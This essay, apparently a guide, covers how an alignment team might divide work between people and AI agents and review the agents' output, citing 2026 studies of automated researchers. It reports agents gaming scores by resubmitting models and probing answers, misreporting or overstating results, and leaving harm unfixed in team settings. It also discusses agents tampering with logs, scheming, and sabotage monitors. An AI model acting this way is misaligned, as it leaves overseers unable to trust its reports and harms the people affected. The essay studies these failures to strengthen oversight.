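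The two writers also disagree about what to automate next. Africa wants people to concentrate on precise questions and strategy, and to build tools that handle execution. Cotton-Barratt would also try to speed up the automation of conceptual research with better training data and benchmarks, because a team that did this well would be most of the way to solving alignment. Cotton-Barratt calls this somewhat fraught, because the same progress could contribute to dangerous technologies, but probably good overall.

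### The jobs that remain

Taken together, the two divisions leave five jobs for people.

| Job | What the person receives | What the person decides | What the person passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting direction | Findings from every project, agents' proposals, the company's plans for its next model | Which questions deserve people and agents, and which to drop | A short list of questions in order of priority, with reasons |
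| Defining measures | A question, such as whether good behavior carries over to new situations | What would count as an answer, and how a model could fake it | A test, or a written standard where no test will do |
| Judging evidence | Agents' reports, with the code and raw results | Whether the result is real and means what the report claims | A finding with a stated level of confidence, or a rejection with the reason |
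| Maintaining infrastructure | Crashes, logs, requests for tools and access | What agents can reach, what the system records, what to fix first | Working tools, complete records and a reliable way to stop the agents |
| Answering for decisions | Findings, objections, a list of what nobody has checked | Whether to stop a line of work, or use its results in training the next model | A signed decision, with reasons, to the company's leaders |

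People keep the first three jobs mainly because agents are still bad at them. Defining measures may be the easiest to neglect, since agents will readily work toward a poor measure. Cotton-Barratt points out that a team might be better at building training methods that produce aligned systems than at measuring how aligned those systems are. If its agents then pushed the best available measure as high as possible, the result could be worse than if people had followed their best guess about how to train the model.

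People should control the infrastructure, even though agents can already write much of the software, because whoever sets the permissions and keeps the logs determines what everyone else can see. If a misaligned agent could edit the logs, the people judging evidence would have only the agent's version of events.

A person would still answer for decisions even if agents had excellent judgment, because the company's leaders need someone they can question, overrule and dismiss. This person should also approve any direct alignment work before it affects a new model, for the reason given above.

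Cotton-Barratt imagines a version of direct work in which people do much less. An AI that was already aligned enough to want to become more aligned would reflect on each change to itself, whereas ordinary training adjusts a model blindly toward a target. This would apply the AI's full ability to the problem. But someone would first have to judge whether the AI was aligned enough to begin, and it would be hard to be confident in that judgment.

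In the team of twelve, one person might set direction, three define measures, five judge evidence, two maintain infrastructure and one answer for decisions. The sabotage monitor already has a good test, so the three people who define measures each take one of the other three projects. Two of the five judges work on the study of training, where flaws are hardest to spot, and the other three judges take one of the remaining projects each. The person who answers for decisions shouldn't also set direction, because someone who has spent two months backing an idea will find it hard to admit that it failed.

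With five people reading instead of twelve, this arrangement cuts the average reading time for each piece of work from 19 minutes to eight. If the three people who define measures can build tests that reliably check half the work, the readers will have an average of 16 minutes for each remaining piece, so building tests is probably a good use of those three people's time.

The team would also face at least 150 interruptions a day at OpenAI's rate. If the two infrastructure people handled every case, they would have about six minutes for each and no time to improve the tools. The judges would have to take some of the cases, which would reduce their eight minutes further. The person who sets direction can't choose 300 questions every morning either, because that would leave less than two minutes for each, so they have to pick a few and let agents break them down.

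### Rebuilding the team or filling its seats

Giving twelve researchers new jobs assumes that the team has to be reorganized. The first argument for this comes from industrial history. Factory owners broke craft work into repeatable steps and reorganized people and machines around them, rather than building machines to do a craftsman's whole job. With algorithmic trading, firms likewise split the trader's job among programs, mathematicians and engineers, then built new systems to control the risk. In both cases, the machines and programs had different strengths and weaknesses from people, and organizations had to redesign the work before they could take full advantage of them.

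On this view, an alignment team should turn into a fleet of specialized agents. Some would search the literature, some would run experiments and others would analyze the results. Each person would direct something like a small research institute. The agents leading projects would bring people updates and requests for guidance, so people would spend less time writing instructions and more time answering questions. The fleet would also be wasteful on purpose. Hundreds of agents might try slight variations of one idea even though nearly all could fail, because each failure uses few resources and one success may be valuable.

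A simpler, competing view is that a company will build an AI that can do everything a researcher does and put it to work. OpenAI's goals of an automated intern and then an automated researcher at least sound like this. If such a system is coming soon, reorganizing could be a waste of time. Factories took decades to reorganize, while a team in crunch time may have less than a year. By the time people had settled into jobs designed around agents' weaknesses, the agents might no longer have them.

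The reply is that even if AI eventually does everything better than people, researchers' roles will change a lot during the transition. This argument is fairly convincing, because crunch time is that transition and a team can't organize itself for a system that doesn't exist yet.

Deliberately running more attempts than needed is harder to defend when a person, rather than a test, has to sort the results. For the sabotage monitor, 200 agents can each try a different variation and a test will pick out the best. In the study of training, 200 agents would produce 200 plausible reports, and one person spending 19 minutes on each would need about eight working days to read them all.

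A team can also reorganize without much advance planning by starting from the way it already works and changing one step at a time. It can use agents' early mistakes to practice catching errors. This approach wastes little effort if an all-purpose AI researcher is developed sooner than expected.

### How scarce human judgment still is

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six leading models on 11 realistic tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and got about as much background as a new hire would. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

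*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the items on the checklist Epoch would use for an employee's work. This doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the job. The models may have met mostly the easier items, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work if a person had submitted it.

In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low in a pilot experiment on other models, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone judging the evidence from the report alone might well have believed it.

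In November, Epoch published another round of tests, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Hong tested six models on real Epoch tasks and graded the results by hand. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

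On research tasks, Hong found that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference makes them poor judges, which is a problem for any team that hopes to save time by having agents judge each other's reports.

These results give limited support for keeping people in charge of direction and evidence. Epoch set the standard itself, and its work isn't alignment research. The agents also got one attempt without help, which is a harder test than they would face on a real team. Agents can already do some of the work. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. If the two rounds' scores are comparable, which they may not be, Anthropic's Fable gained 17 points in about a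 month while OpenAI's Astra gained none.

Another Epoch experiment comes closer to original research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes agents that tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

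EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Matches Best Human Baseline Using About 43% of Resources* (2026) gives evidence on the other side. It covers TasteVal, a test by P-Zero Research of how well an AI chooses experiments. A fixed coding agent carries out each proposal, so the score depends on the choice of experiment, not programming skill. Across eight AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human baseline with about 43% as many experimental resources.

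Choosing experiments is a large part of what researchers mean by taste, so this result counts against any general claim that human judgment will stay scarce. But it is a narrower skill than setting direction, which the test didn't measure because the people who built it had already chosen the eight problems. The team of twelve should probably let agents choose the experiments on the sabotage monitor, even when its own researchers would have chosen differently. It has much less reason to let agents decide whether the monitor deserves more effort than the study of training.

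Africa also allows that AI's taste could improve suddenly, as its command of language once did, if taste turns out to be ordinary reasoning plus a search through many possibilities. Better ways to check claims about alignment would have a similar effect. For example, a tool that quickly turned a proposed definition of deception into predictions that agents could test would make precise questions much easier to automate. One person told Africa that people might no longer have better views than AI by the end of 2026. Africa considered this highly speculative, and it looks premature given Epoch's results. Still, it makes sense for a team to keep testing models on the jobs it has reserved for people. Africa suggests, with low confidence, having models propose research directions and rating the proposals for taste.

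### Hiring, training and pay

Africa advises against hiring or funding people mainly to carry out specified work, which may be getting easier to hand to agents. It favors senior researchers who are good at choosing a direction, because their choices now matter more. A researcher with two assistants who picks the wrong question wastes three people's time, while someone on the team of twelve would also waste the work of 25 agents. Africa also recommends hiring people who are unusually good at getting work out of models, and perhaps people with management experience, since organizing agents may be somewhat like organizing people. More tentatively, it suggests hiring large numbers of people with good taste.

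Taste is hard to assess in an interview, and a team can easily mistake agreement with its own views for good judgment. The team could give candidates an agent's report with a known flaw, such as GPT-6 Astra's account of its pilot experiment, and see who asks why 22% of the runs returned nothing. It could also ask candidates to choose among several experiments whose results the team already knows.

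"Africa" doesn't discuss where the next generation of senior researchers would come from. Today's senior researchers mostly developed their judgment through years of doing the work that agents are now taking over. Someone who has debugged a hundred failed training runs has a good idea of what a suspicious result looks like.

How much this matters depends on how long crunch time lasts. If it lasts six months, a junior researcher won't have time to become a senior one. If it lasts several years, or comes in bursts, a team that hires only seniors will have nobody to replace them. Some kinds of training take so little time that they are worthwhile in either case. A junior researcher could write down a prediction before an agent runs an experiment and then compare it with the result. With 300 agents at work, juniors would have far more results to learn from than any earlier generation had. They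 could also repeat a few of the agents' experiments by hand, which would teach them the craft and catch errors. If one of the five judges were a junior who spent two days a week on this training, the team would lose 8% of its reading time.

People who automate their own jobs have a financial reason to hold back. A researcher who writes down how to spot a bad report, so that agents can learn to do it, becomes easier to replace. Software that records staff at work may well speed up safety research, but it could also supply the data to train their replacements, so staff will want a credible promise about this. The organization could pay them for the data. It could also guarantee a year's salary to anyone whose job an agent takes over, which would remove much of the reason to withhold knowledge.

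Shares in the company protect employees if AI makes the company rich while the market value of their skills collapses. But at an AI company, shares also give employees a financial reason to go faster. This is a problem for the person who answers for decisions, who may one day have to recommend a pause. A fixed salary that continues even if the company closes the team would suit that person better. A nonprofit usually has no shares to offer, so it would have to rely on guarantees or on separate agreements for particular scenarios.

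Leaders also need to tell people what kind of plan the team is following before they join. Some teams will change their plans whenever the evidence changes, while others will make one large bet early and stick to it. Either can be reasonable, but a researcher who expects to spend three years studying models' internal computations should know before accepting the job that the work might change after three weeks.

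## How work is assigned to agents

The person who sets direction for the team of twelve can assign each question to a group of agents. For example, a question from the project on why good behavior in training sometimes fails to carry over might be how to make a model less sycophantic, even in conversations unlike the ones in training. Five agents would have two days to find a way.

### Choosing the question

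Some work can be handed to agents much earlier than the rest. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (Hobbhahn, 2025) distinguishes between automating a pipeline and automating research. A pipeline is a procedure people have already designed, such as attacking a model with trick requests to find its weaknesses. At first, a model writes simple attacks from a human recipe. People then add more expert knowledge, and later thousands of agents attack around the clock. Agents invent new kinds of attack only at the last step. Automating research means letting agents choose what to try. Hobbhahn expects this to begin with well-defined projects of about 30 minutes, in which the agents' own ideas are mostly useless, and to end with loosely defined projects that last months.

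In April 2025, Hobbhahn thought AI could already run many safety pipelines, but he was much more skeptical that it could do research. Pipelines are still a sensible place to start because agents need little judgment to run them, and a finished pipeline can improve as soon as a stronger model comes out. The team of twelve could start by having agents write new sabotage scenarios for its monitor.

Two experiments at Anthropic have since shown that agents can also do some real research if people choose the problem and build good tests for it. Delegation is much riskier without such tests. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that agents working on hard-to-check tasks could produce "compelling but catastrophically misleading" safety assessments even if none of them is scheming. Sycophancy is a reasonable early assignment because researchers have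 already published several tests for it. It also suits a group of agents, which can try many short training runs at once. Hobbhahn warns that research is harder to hand over in bulk when each step depends on the one before.

### Nine agents on one problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a team of nine automated alignment researchers (AARs), agents set up to propose, run and report alignment experiments with little human help. Each was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 in its own isolated workspace. They worked on how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

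The agents tried to raise a single number, the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (best possible score − weak teacher's score)

The best possible score is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the best possible score is 80%, the student has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, or 0.75 of it.

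Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. Some of that score may reflect tuning to the test, because the agents could submit answers without limit. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that, on new kinds of data, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. The researchers also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which could easily be chance.

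Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools for reading a model's internals or thinking about giving some training examples more weight than others. When Wen and colleagues left out these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still got almost three times the human score.

Agents did worse with more detailed instructions. The researchers tried a fixed workflow in which agents proposed ideas, made a plan, wrote the code, ran a small test, ran the full training and analyzed the result, but agents did better without it. If an idea rested on a doubtful assumption, agents without the workflow would first run a quick test of the assumption, whereas agents following it rushed into a full experiment. Giving agents a long list of specific ideas, which Claude had written in advance, also worked badly.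 Many of the ideas were variations on a few favorites, and others sounded good but failed. These lessons come from development runs, and the researchers didn't confirm them at full scale.

### Ten problems and 28 human researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get past a model's safety training).

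Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Four other agents first surveyed the literature for them. In each attempt, an agent proposed a method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator. The evaluator scored it on three to five public tests and checked that it hadn't become much worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Agents could not train on test data or copy answers from a stronger model.

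For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a test the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the bad behavior in almost all of the simulated conversations another AI system ran as an audit. The improvements varied a lot. The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the best for sycophancy closed only 26%.

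For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour each for model use, five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, plus the GPUs, while a researcher paid $150 an hour could cost $1,200 for one idea.

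But the comparison favors the agents. They could revise a method after seeing its score, while the researchers had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so it probably partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, and they note that researchers at leading labs might have had better ideas.

The test of human-supplied ideas matters more for a team deciding how to use its people. In 30 runs, the agents started from a researcher's idea, which they had to implement faithfully before they could change or abandon it. In another 30, they chose their own direction. Both groups of runs did about equally well. All the agents had read the same survey of human research, so the result doesn't mean that research was useless to them. It suggests that when a problem has good tests, an experienced researcher should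 spend the day improving those tests instead of thinking up a method.

The experiment has other limits. The main runs used models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and nobody checked whether the improvements survive extensive further training. The check on general abilities was rather loose. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the methods still passed because the test was too small to rule out chance.

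A smaller study came closer to what a company would do in crunch time. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Training on this data raised that version's score on an audit of the ten failures to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had optimized for that audit, so the result is weak evidence about the model's alignment in general.

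### Writing the brief

Chen and colleagues gave their agents a briefing with five parts: a definition of the failure, the scoring method, the tests with the model's current scores, a warning about the hidden test, and the rules. The sample below adapts this briefing to the team's question and adds what a manager would need. The current scores in the sample are invented.

For example, a team could assign five agents to find a way to train a model to keep a correct answer when a user disagrees and to give honest feedback on work the user is proud of, while still changing its mind when the user has a good argument. Three tests measure answers under pressure (current score 0.55), feedback on users' work (0.40), and advice about personal disputes (0.30). The overall score is the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each, and a hidden test will use longer conversations. The agents may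 not use test data or answers from a stronger model, and they may submit each trained model only once. A method fails if the model gets worse at general tasks or starts to contradict users who are right. Each agent has one GPU and 30 minutes of training per attempt. Agent 1 starts with the choice of training examples, Agent 2 with the training objective, Agent 3 with the model's internal activity, Agent 4 with how people learn to disagree politely, and Agent 5 with anything it chooses. They leave these starting points when the evidence favors something else. Before each run, an agent posts its method and the reason it might work, and afterward it posts the result, even if it is bad. Agent 5 also tries out the leading model in full conversations and may change any agent's training code. Work ends after 48 hours, or after 50 attempts by the group without a new best score. If a test looks broken,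 the agents stop and ask the person who designed it.

The brief says nothing about the order of the work because fixed workflows did badly in the earlier experiment. It is much stricter about scoring. On the feedback test, a rise from 0.40 to 0.70 closes half the gap, since the model has gained 0.30 of a possible 0.60. Suppose a method closes 90% of the gap on two tests and 1% on the third. The ordinary average would be about 60%, but the geometric mean is

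(0.90 × 0.90 × 0.01)^(1/3) ≈ 0.20

so agents can't do well by ignoring the hardest test.

Several tests are necessary because agents readily find a method that works on only one. When Chen and colleagues scored a group of agents on a single test of resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads), the group's best method closed 71% of the gap on that test. It closed 2% of the gap on one similar test and −12% on another, where it made the model worse.

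The rules against side effects matter too. In a longer run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest score was 48, partly because the model refused harmless requests. The best method that passed every check scored 22. A model tested for sycophancy could similarly improve its score by disagreeing with everyone.

The rule that each model can be submitted only once addresses the most common kind of cheating in the August experiment. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in case it scored higher by chance. No list of rules will cover every kind of cheating, so the hidden test is there partly to catch what the rules miss. In the April experiment, some agents worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score, and the researchers had not foreseen any of the tricks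 the agents used.

### Setting a budget and a stopping rule

A budget is easy to set but doesn't show when further work has become pointless. Chen and colleagues ran twelve agents for a week on each of two larger models. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the agents found their best method 80 hours before the end, and another 112 submissions produced nothing better. Each agent had eight GPUs, so those 80 hours used up to 7,680 GPU-hours. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best score was 18.3 by the third day and rose to 21.6 on the last. Stopping both runs after four days would have saved a lot of GPU time on the 72-billion-parameter model but might have lost part of the later gain on the smaller one.

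The sample brief therefore sets both a time limit and a limit on failed attempts. The limit of 50 failed attempts is a guess. It would have prevented at least 62 submissions on the larger model, but a difficult problem might need more attempts.

A score may also keep rising after it stops being useful. For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the ranking. On the audit's ten-point scale, where lower is safer, the deception score fell from 8.1 for a method near the bottom to 5.4 for one in the middle, but the method near the top that the researchers had selected scored 5.7. The prompt injection scores followed much the same pattern. This evidence is weak because they tested only four methods for each failure, but it is a good reason to run the hidden test partway through. If the public scores have risen since the last check and the hidden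 score hasn't, another day of the same work probably isn't worthwhile. The agents shouldn't see the hidden score, or they will start to optimize for it too.

### Spreading agents out and sharing results

Giving agents different starting points helped a lot in the April experiment but not in August, when Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas for resisting jailbreaks. That group did no better than groups with one shared idea or none. Its agents explored more widely at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts.

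The later agents ran on a stronger model and had a survey of the literature, which may have given them enough good places to start. The problems were different too, and the April comparison had only one group of nine agents per condition. A vague direction takes a minute to write, so the team may as well provide one. It shouldn't spend hours on detailed plans for each agent or expect the group to stay spread out.

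Agents also need to see each other's results, or five of them may repeat the same failure. In August, each agent posted its results and code to a shared forum, where a leaderboard ranked every method. After 150 attempts, a group working on sycophancy closed 23% of the gap with the forum and 17% without it. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, and runs of the same version can differ by more than those 6 percentage points, so the forum's benefit is plausible but uncertain.

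How agents search the shared results also seems to matter. Wen and colleagues got the best performance by copying all findings into each agent's workspace. When agents used a searchable database instead, they found only what they already knew to look for.

In the August experiment, agents had to describe each method in a short paper before they saw its score, and they couldn't edit the paper afterward. This stops an agent from inventing a reason for a lucky result, and it gives human reviewers something readable.

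### When no agent is responsible for the whole

In both experiments, each agent carried a method from idea to trained model. Many jobs are too big for one agent and must be divided. However, earlier work on Anthropic's research blog showed that teams of agents can be more effective but less aligned than single agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

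One of their tasks was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost per patient below about $1,000. The agents had to choose between these targets because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and a program that met the cost target could treat only 14 people.

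One study gave the same job either to a single agent or to a manager agent that divided it among eight coding agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the group's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. So an alignment team can't predict how a group of agents will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the same group on a different job.

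Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data. When they saw that it missed sick patients, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to ignore the harm, explain it away or call it another agent's job. The gap on the sepsis task averaged 24 points across all five models, and it shrank to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. These behaviors explained much less of the gap on the news task, and the analysis can't prove that they caused the gap on either task.

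The researchers tried several obvious remedies, but none reliably closed the gap. They had agents review each other's work, and also tried using separate agents or the manager as reviewers. These reviews were unreliable even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two most capable models. The researchers also required agents to report concerns to the manager, and told every agent that it was personally responsible for safety. The second instruction perhaps fell short because each agent could still assume that another would act.

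Two measures did help, especially together. The manager appointed one coding agent as safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any file. The manager also wrote a safety specification stating what the whole system had to achieve, and gave it to every agent before dividing up the work. The table shows how many points each arrangement added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged across the five models.

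| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead only | 26 | 1.5 |
| Safety specification only | 15 | 5 |
| Both | 32 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 | 12 |

Having a lead seems to help by ensuring that somebody tests the system and fixes it. The specification barely changed how often agents tested anything, but it apparently made them more cautious in their own parts. On the news task, having a lead without the specification made almost no difference, so a team should use both.

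This is a modest precaution for the sycophancy assignment, because each of the five agents already carries out a method from start to finish. It matters more for the sabotage monitor, where one agent might write the scenarios, another the alarm, and a third the code that connects them. Each part could pass its own tests while the finished monitor missed most sabotage.

All the agents in the study were cooperative Claude models, so the evidence doesn't cover a scheming safety lead. Such a lead would be better placed than anyone else in the group to sabotage the work, because it has permission to change any file. The people who maintain the infrastructure should therefore keep the logs and the hidden test out of its reach.

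### A supervisor that keeps agents on the question

Groups can also fail by drifting toward easier questions, especially when there is no score to guide them. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tried to prevent this in Station, a simulated research community where six agents choose their own projects, run experiments and publish papers for each other.

One agent becomes the Supervisor and can no longer run experiments or publish. After a short period of free exploration, every other agent sends the Supervisor a proposal in which it explains why its question matters and commits to working on it for at least 60 rounds of a 300-round run. The Supervisor normally checks on each agent every 10 rounds. It has instructions to reject almost every request to change direction early, even after bad results, and it may not suggest research ideas of its own.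 Every 50 rounds, agents must also stop and assess their work as an outside expert would.

Du and Chung gave Station the research questions from three published papers but withheld the answers. On average, its agents rediscovered 63% of the papers' findings, compared with 15% for an OpenAI system in which one agent delegates to others, and 14% to 21% for another automated research system. On one of the papers, removing the Supervisor and the periodic self-assessment reduced the share from 76% to 58%. Du and Chung removed the two together, so the Supervisor's contribution to the drop is unknown.

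Unlike the safety lead, who can change anyone's work, the Supervisor can't change an agent's work but can stop the agent from abandoning it. The team of twelve might want a safety lead for the monitor and a Supervisor for the study of training, where a discouraged agent could easily switch to something that produces neater graphs.

Holding agents to a question for 60 rounds is consistent with the finding that rigid workflows do harm, because Station fixes the question but leaves the method open, while the failed workflow fixed the steps. It also makes sense to be stricter when there is no score, because an agent that switches to an easier question may convince itself that the easier question was more important. On a scored problem, it would soon learn whether changing direction was right.

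A supervisor can't make a bad question worth pursuing. Du and Chung asked an author of one of the original papers to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper's findings. The author gave three-quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they dwelt on minor details. An agent that works on one of these low-rated proposals for the 60 rounds it committed to wastes more time than one that gives up early, so a person should probably approve proposals before agents start on them.

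### Closing or extending the run

When the sycophancy group reaches its stopping rule, somebody has to decide what happens next. If its best method also does well on the hidden test, the team can close the run and send the method for review. If scores were still rising at 48 hours, an extension may be worthwhile. If the public scores rose and the hidden score didn't, the tests are probably at fault, and the assignment should go back to the person who designed them. Station has a similar rule for unscored work, requiring an agent to either formally extend its project or submit a new proposal at the end of its 60 rounds.

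A team can also use an extension to learn how to run agents better, provided it doesn't change everything at once. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) treats the starting directions, shared memory, stopping rule and evaluator as separate parts of a system. If the team adds a literature survey and a new test on the same day, it won't know which one changed the results.

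If all 300 agents worked in groups of five on scored problems, the team would have 60 groups. At the rate of the August experiment, they would make about 9,000 attempts every two days, too many to read. But if each group sent only its best method for review, the five people who judge evidence would have 12 methods each and about 80 minutes per method, instead of eight minutes. The person who sets direction would have about 16 minutes to choose each question. This arrangement works only for groups with a reliable score.

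## How agents' work is reviewed

When a group of agents submits its best method, someone has to decide whether the result is real and what it means. Agents produce results much faster than people can judge them, so human checking limits the speed of the whole team until handoff ends it.

Amdahl's law shows how strict the limit is. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described it in 1967 for machines with many processors. If a share s of a job can't go any faster and the rest goes k times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

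1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

Suppose a project used to take 100 days, including 20 days of checking. If agents do the other 80 days' work 50 times faster, that work takes 1.6 days. Checking still takes 20 days, so the project takes 21.6 days and is about 4.6 times faster overall. Infinitely fast agents would raise this only to 5 times. With agents that are 50 times faster, a tool that halved the checking time would raise it to about 8.6 times.

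The law is probably too generous here, because it assumes the amount of checking stays the same, but agents also multiply the number of results to check. Suppose each of the 60 groups of agents in the team of twelve sends in one result a day, and a careful check takes an hour. One of the five judges is busy helping agents that are stuck, and the other four each have five hours a day for reading, so they can check 20 of the 60 results. After 20 working days, 800 results are unread, and the four judges would need another 40 days to read them even if the agents sent nothing new.

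This team's review capacity, the amount of agent output it can check to a stated standard in a given time, is 20 results a day. The judges could look at all 60 results by spending 20 minutes on each, but they would rarely have time to open the logs, which would lower the standard.

### Choosing what to read

A team that can't read everything can sort results by how much harm an error would do and how easily a test would expose it. The table shows one way to divide the 20 hours, using invented numbers.

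| Kind of result | Example | Results a day | Check | Judges' hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check, little harm | New scenarios for testing the sabotage monitor | 30 | Automatic tests, plus an hour each on 2 random results | 2 |
| Easy to check, serious harm | A change to the monitor the company is using | 8 | Automatic tests, a rerun and 15 minutes with a judge | 2 |
| Hard to check, little harm | An idea about why good behavior fails to carry over | 14 | An hour each on 4 random results | 4 |
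| Hard to check, serious harm | A finding that will shape the next model's training | 8 | 90 minutes each with a judge | 12 |

Eight results take up 60% of the reading time, and 38 go unread. The team can still use those 38 but should label them as unchecked. The harm an error could do also changes over time. An idea about training is harmless while it only suggests the next experiment, but it needs a proper reading as soon as another project depends on it. A person should do the sorting, or at least set the rules for it, because an agent that misjudges its own result may also misjudge how much checking it needs.

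The judges should choose their samples at random. If they read whatever looks interesting, they learn little about the rest. Even a random sample is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Suppose 5% of results are seriously wrong and the judges check 20. The chance that all 20 are sound is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the sample includes at least one bad result 64% of the time. (This treats the 20 as drawn from a very large pool. With exactly three bad results among 60, the figure is 71%.) But judges also miss errors. If they notice half of them, each check exposes one with a probability of 2.5%, and the chance of finding at least one is

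1 − 0.975^20 ≈ 0.40

So on most days the judges would find nothing wrong. If 20 checks turn up nothing, the true error rate could still be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. A 95% chance of catching at least one error at the 5% rate requires almost 120 checks, or about 20 working days at the table's six random readings a day.

Sampling also removes very few errors. If three of 60 results are bad, a random sample of 20 will include one of them on average, and the judges will notice it half the time, so an average of 2.5 bad results will get through. Sampling is mainly useful for showing that a kind of work has started to go wrong. When judges find an error, they should next look at other results from the same group and the same method, since errors often cluster.

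The assumption that judges notice half of errors is a guess, but a team can measure its own rate by putting reports with known flaws into the judges' queue and counting how many they catch. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a larger version, in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with agents' help. Neither exercise covers the kinds of error that nobody thinks to plant.

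### Checking the records as well as the report

An agent's report can mislead without containing a false statement. Owen and Bye asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training method and gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours. Both struggled and began to repeat nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Claude Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model), but its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention its repeats.

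Suppose the scores of identical runs vary by chance, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the mean, even if the method does nothing. A judge can spot this almost immediately from a list of all ten runs, but can't tell it from a real improvement after seeing only the best score.

Both write-ups also overstated how new the methods were. They described in detail mechanisms that had little effect, and barely mentioned earlier work the models had drawn on. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and left out improvements that didn't count. Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves, which removed much of the benefit of using agents.

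One defense is an independent rerun, in which another agent or a person repeats the experiment from the saved code and instructions. For a training method, this means training a new model from a new random starting point, because retesting a model that scored well by luck would mostly reproduce its score. A held-out test, like the hidden one in the August 2026 experiment with automated researchers, catches methods that work only on the public tests. A team that keeps choosing methods by their held-out scores gradually tunes its work to the held-out test, so it needs new ones from time to time.

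Comparing a report with the experiment's records takes even less effort and can catch many problems. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories contributed unpublished ideas for follow-up research, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, and listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the records. If software could do this check reliably, it would remove 84% of the papers before a scientist had to read any, leaving 21 that still didn't meet all the conditions.

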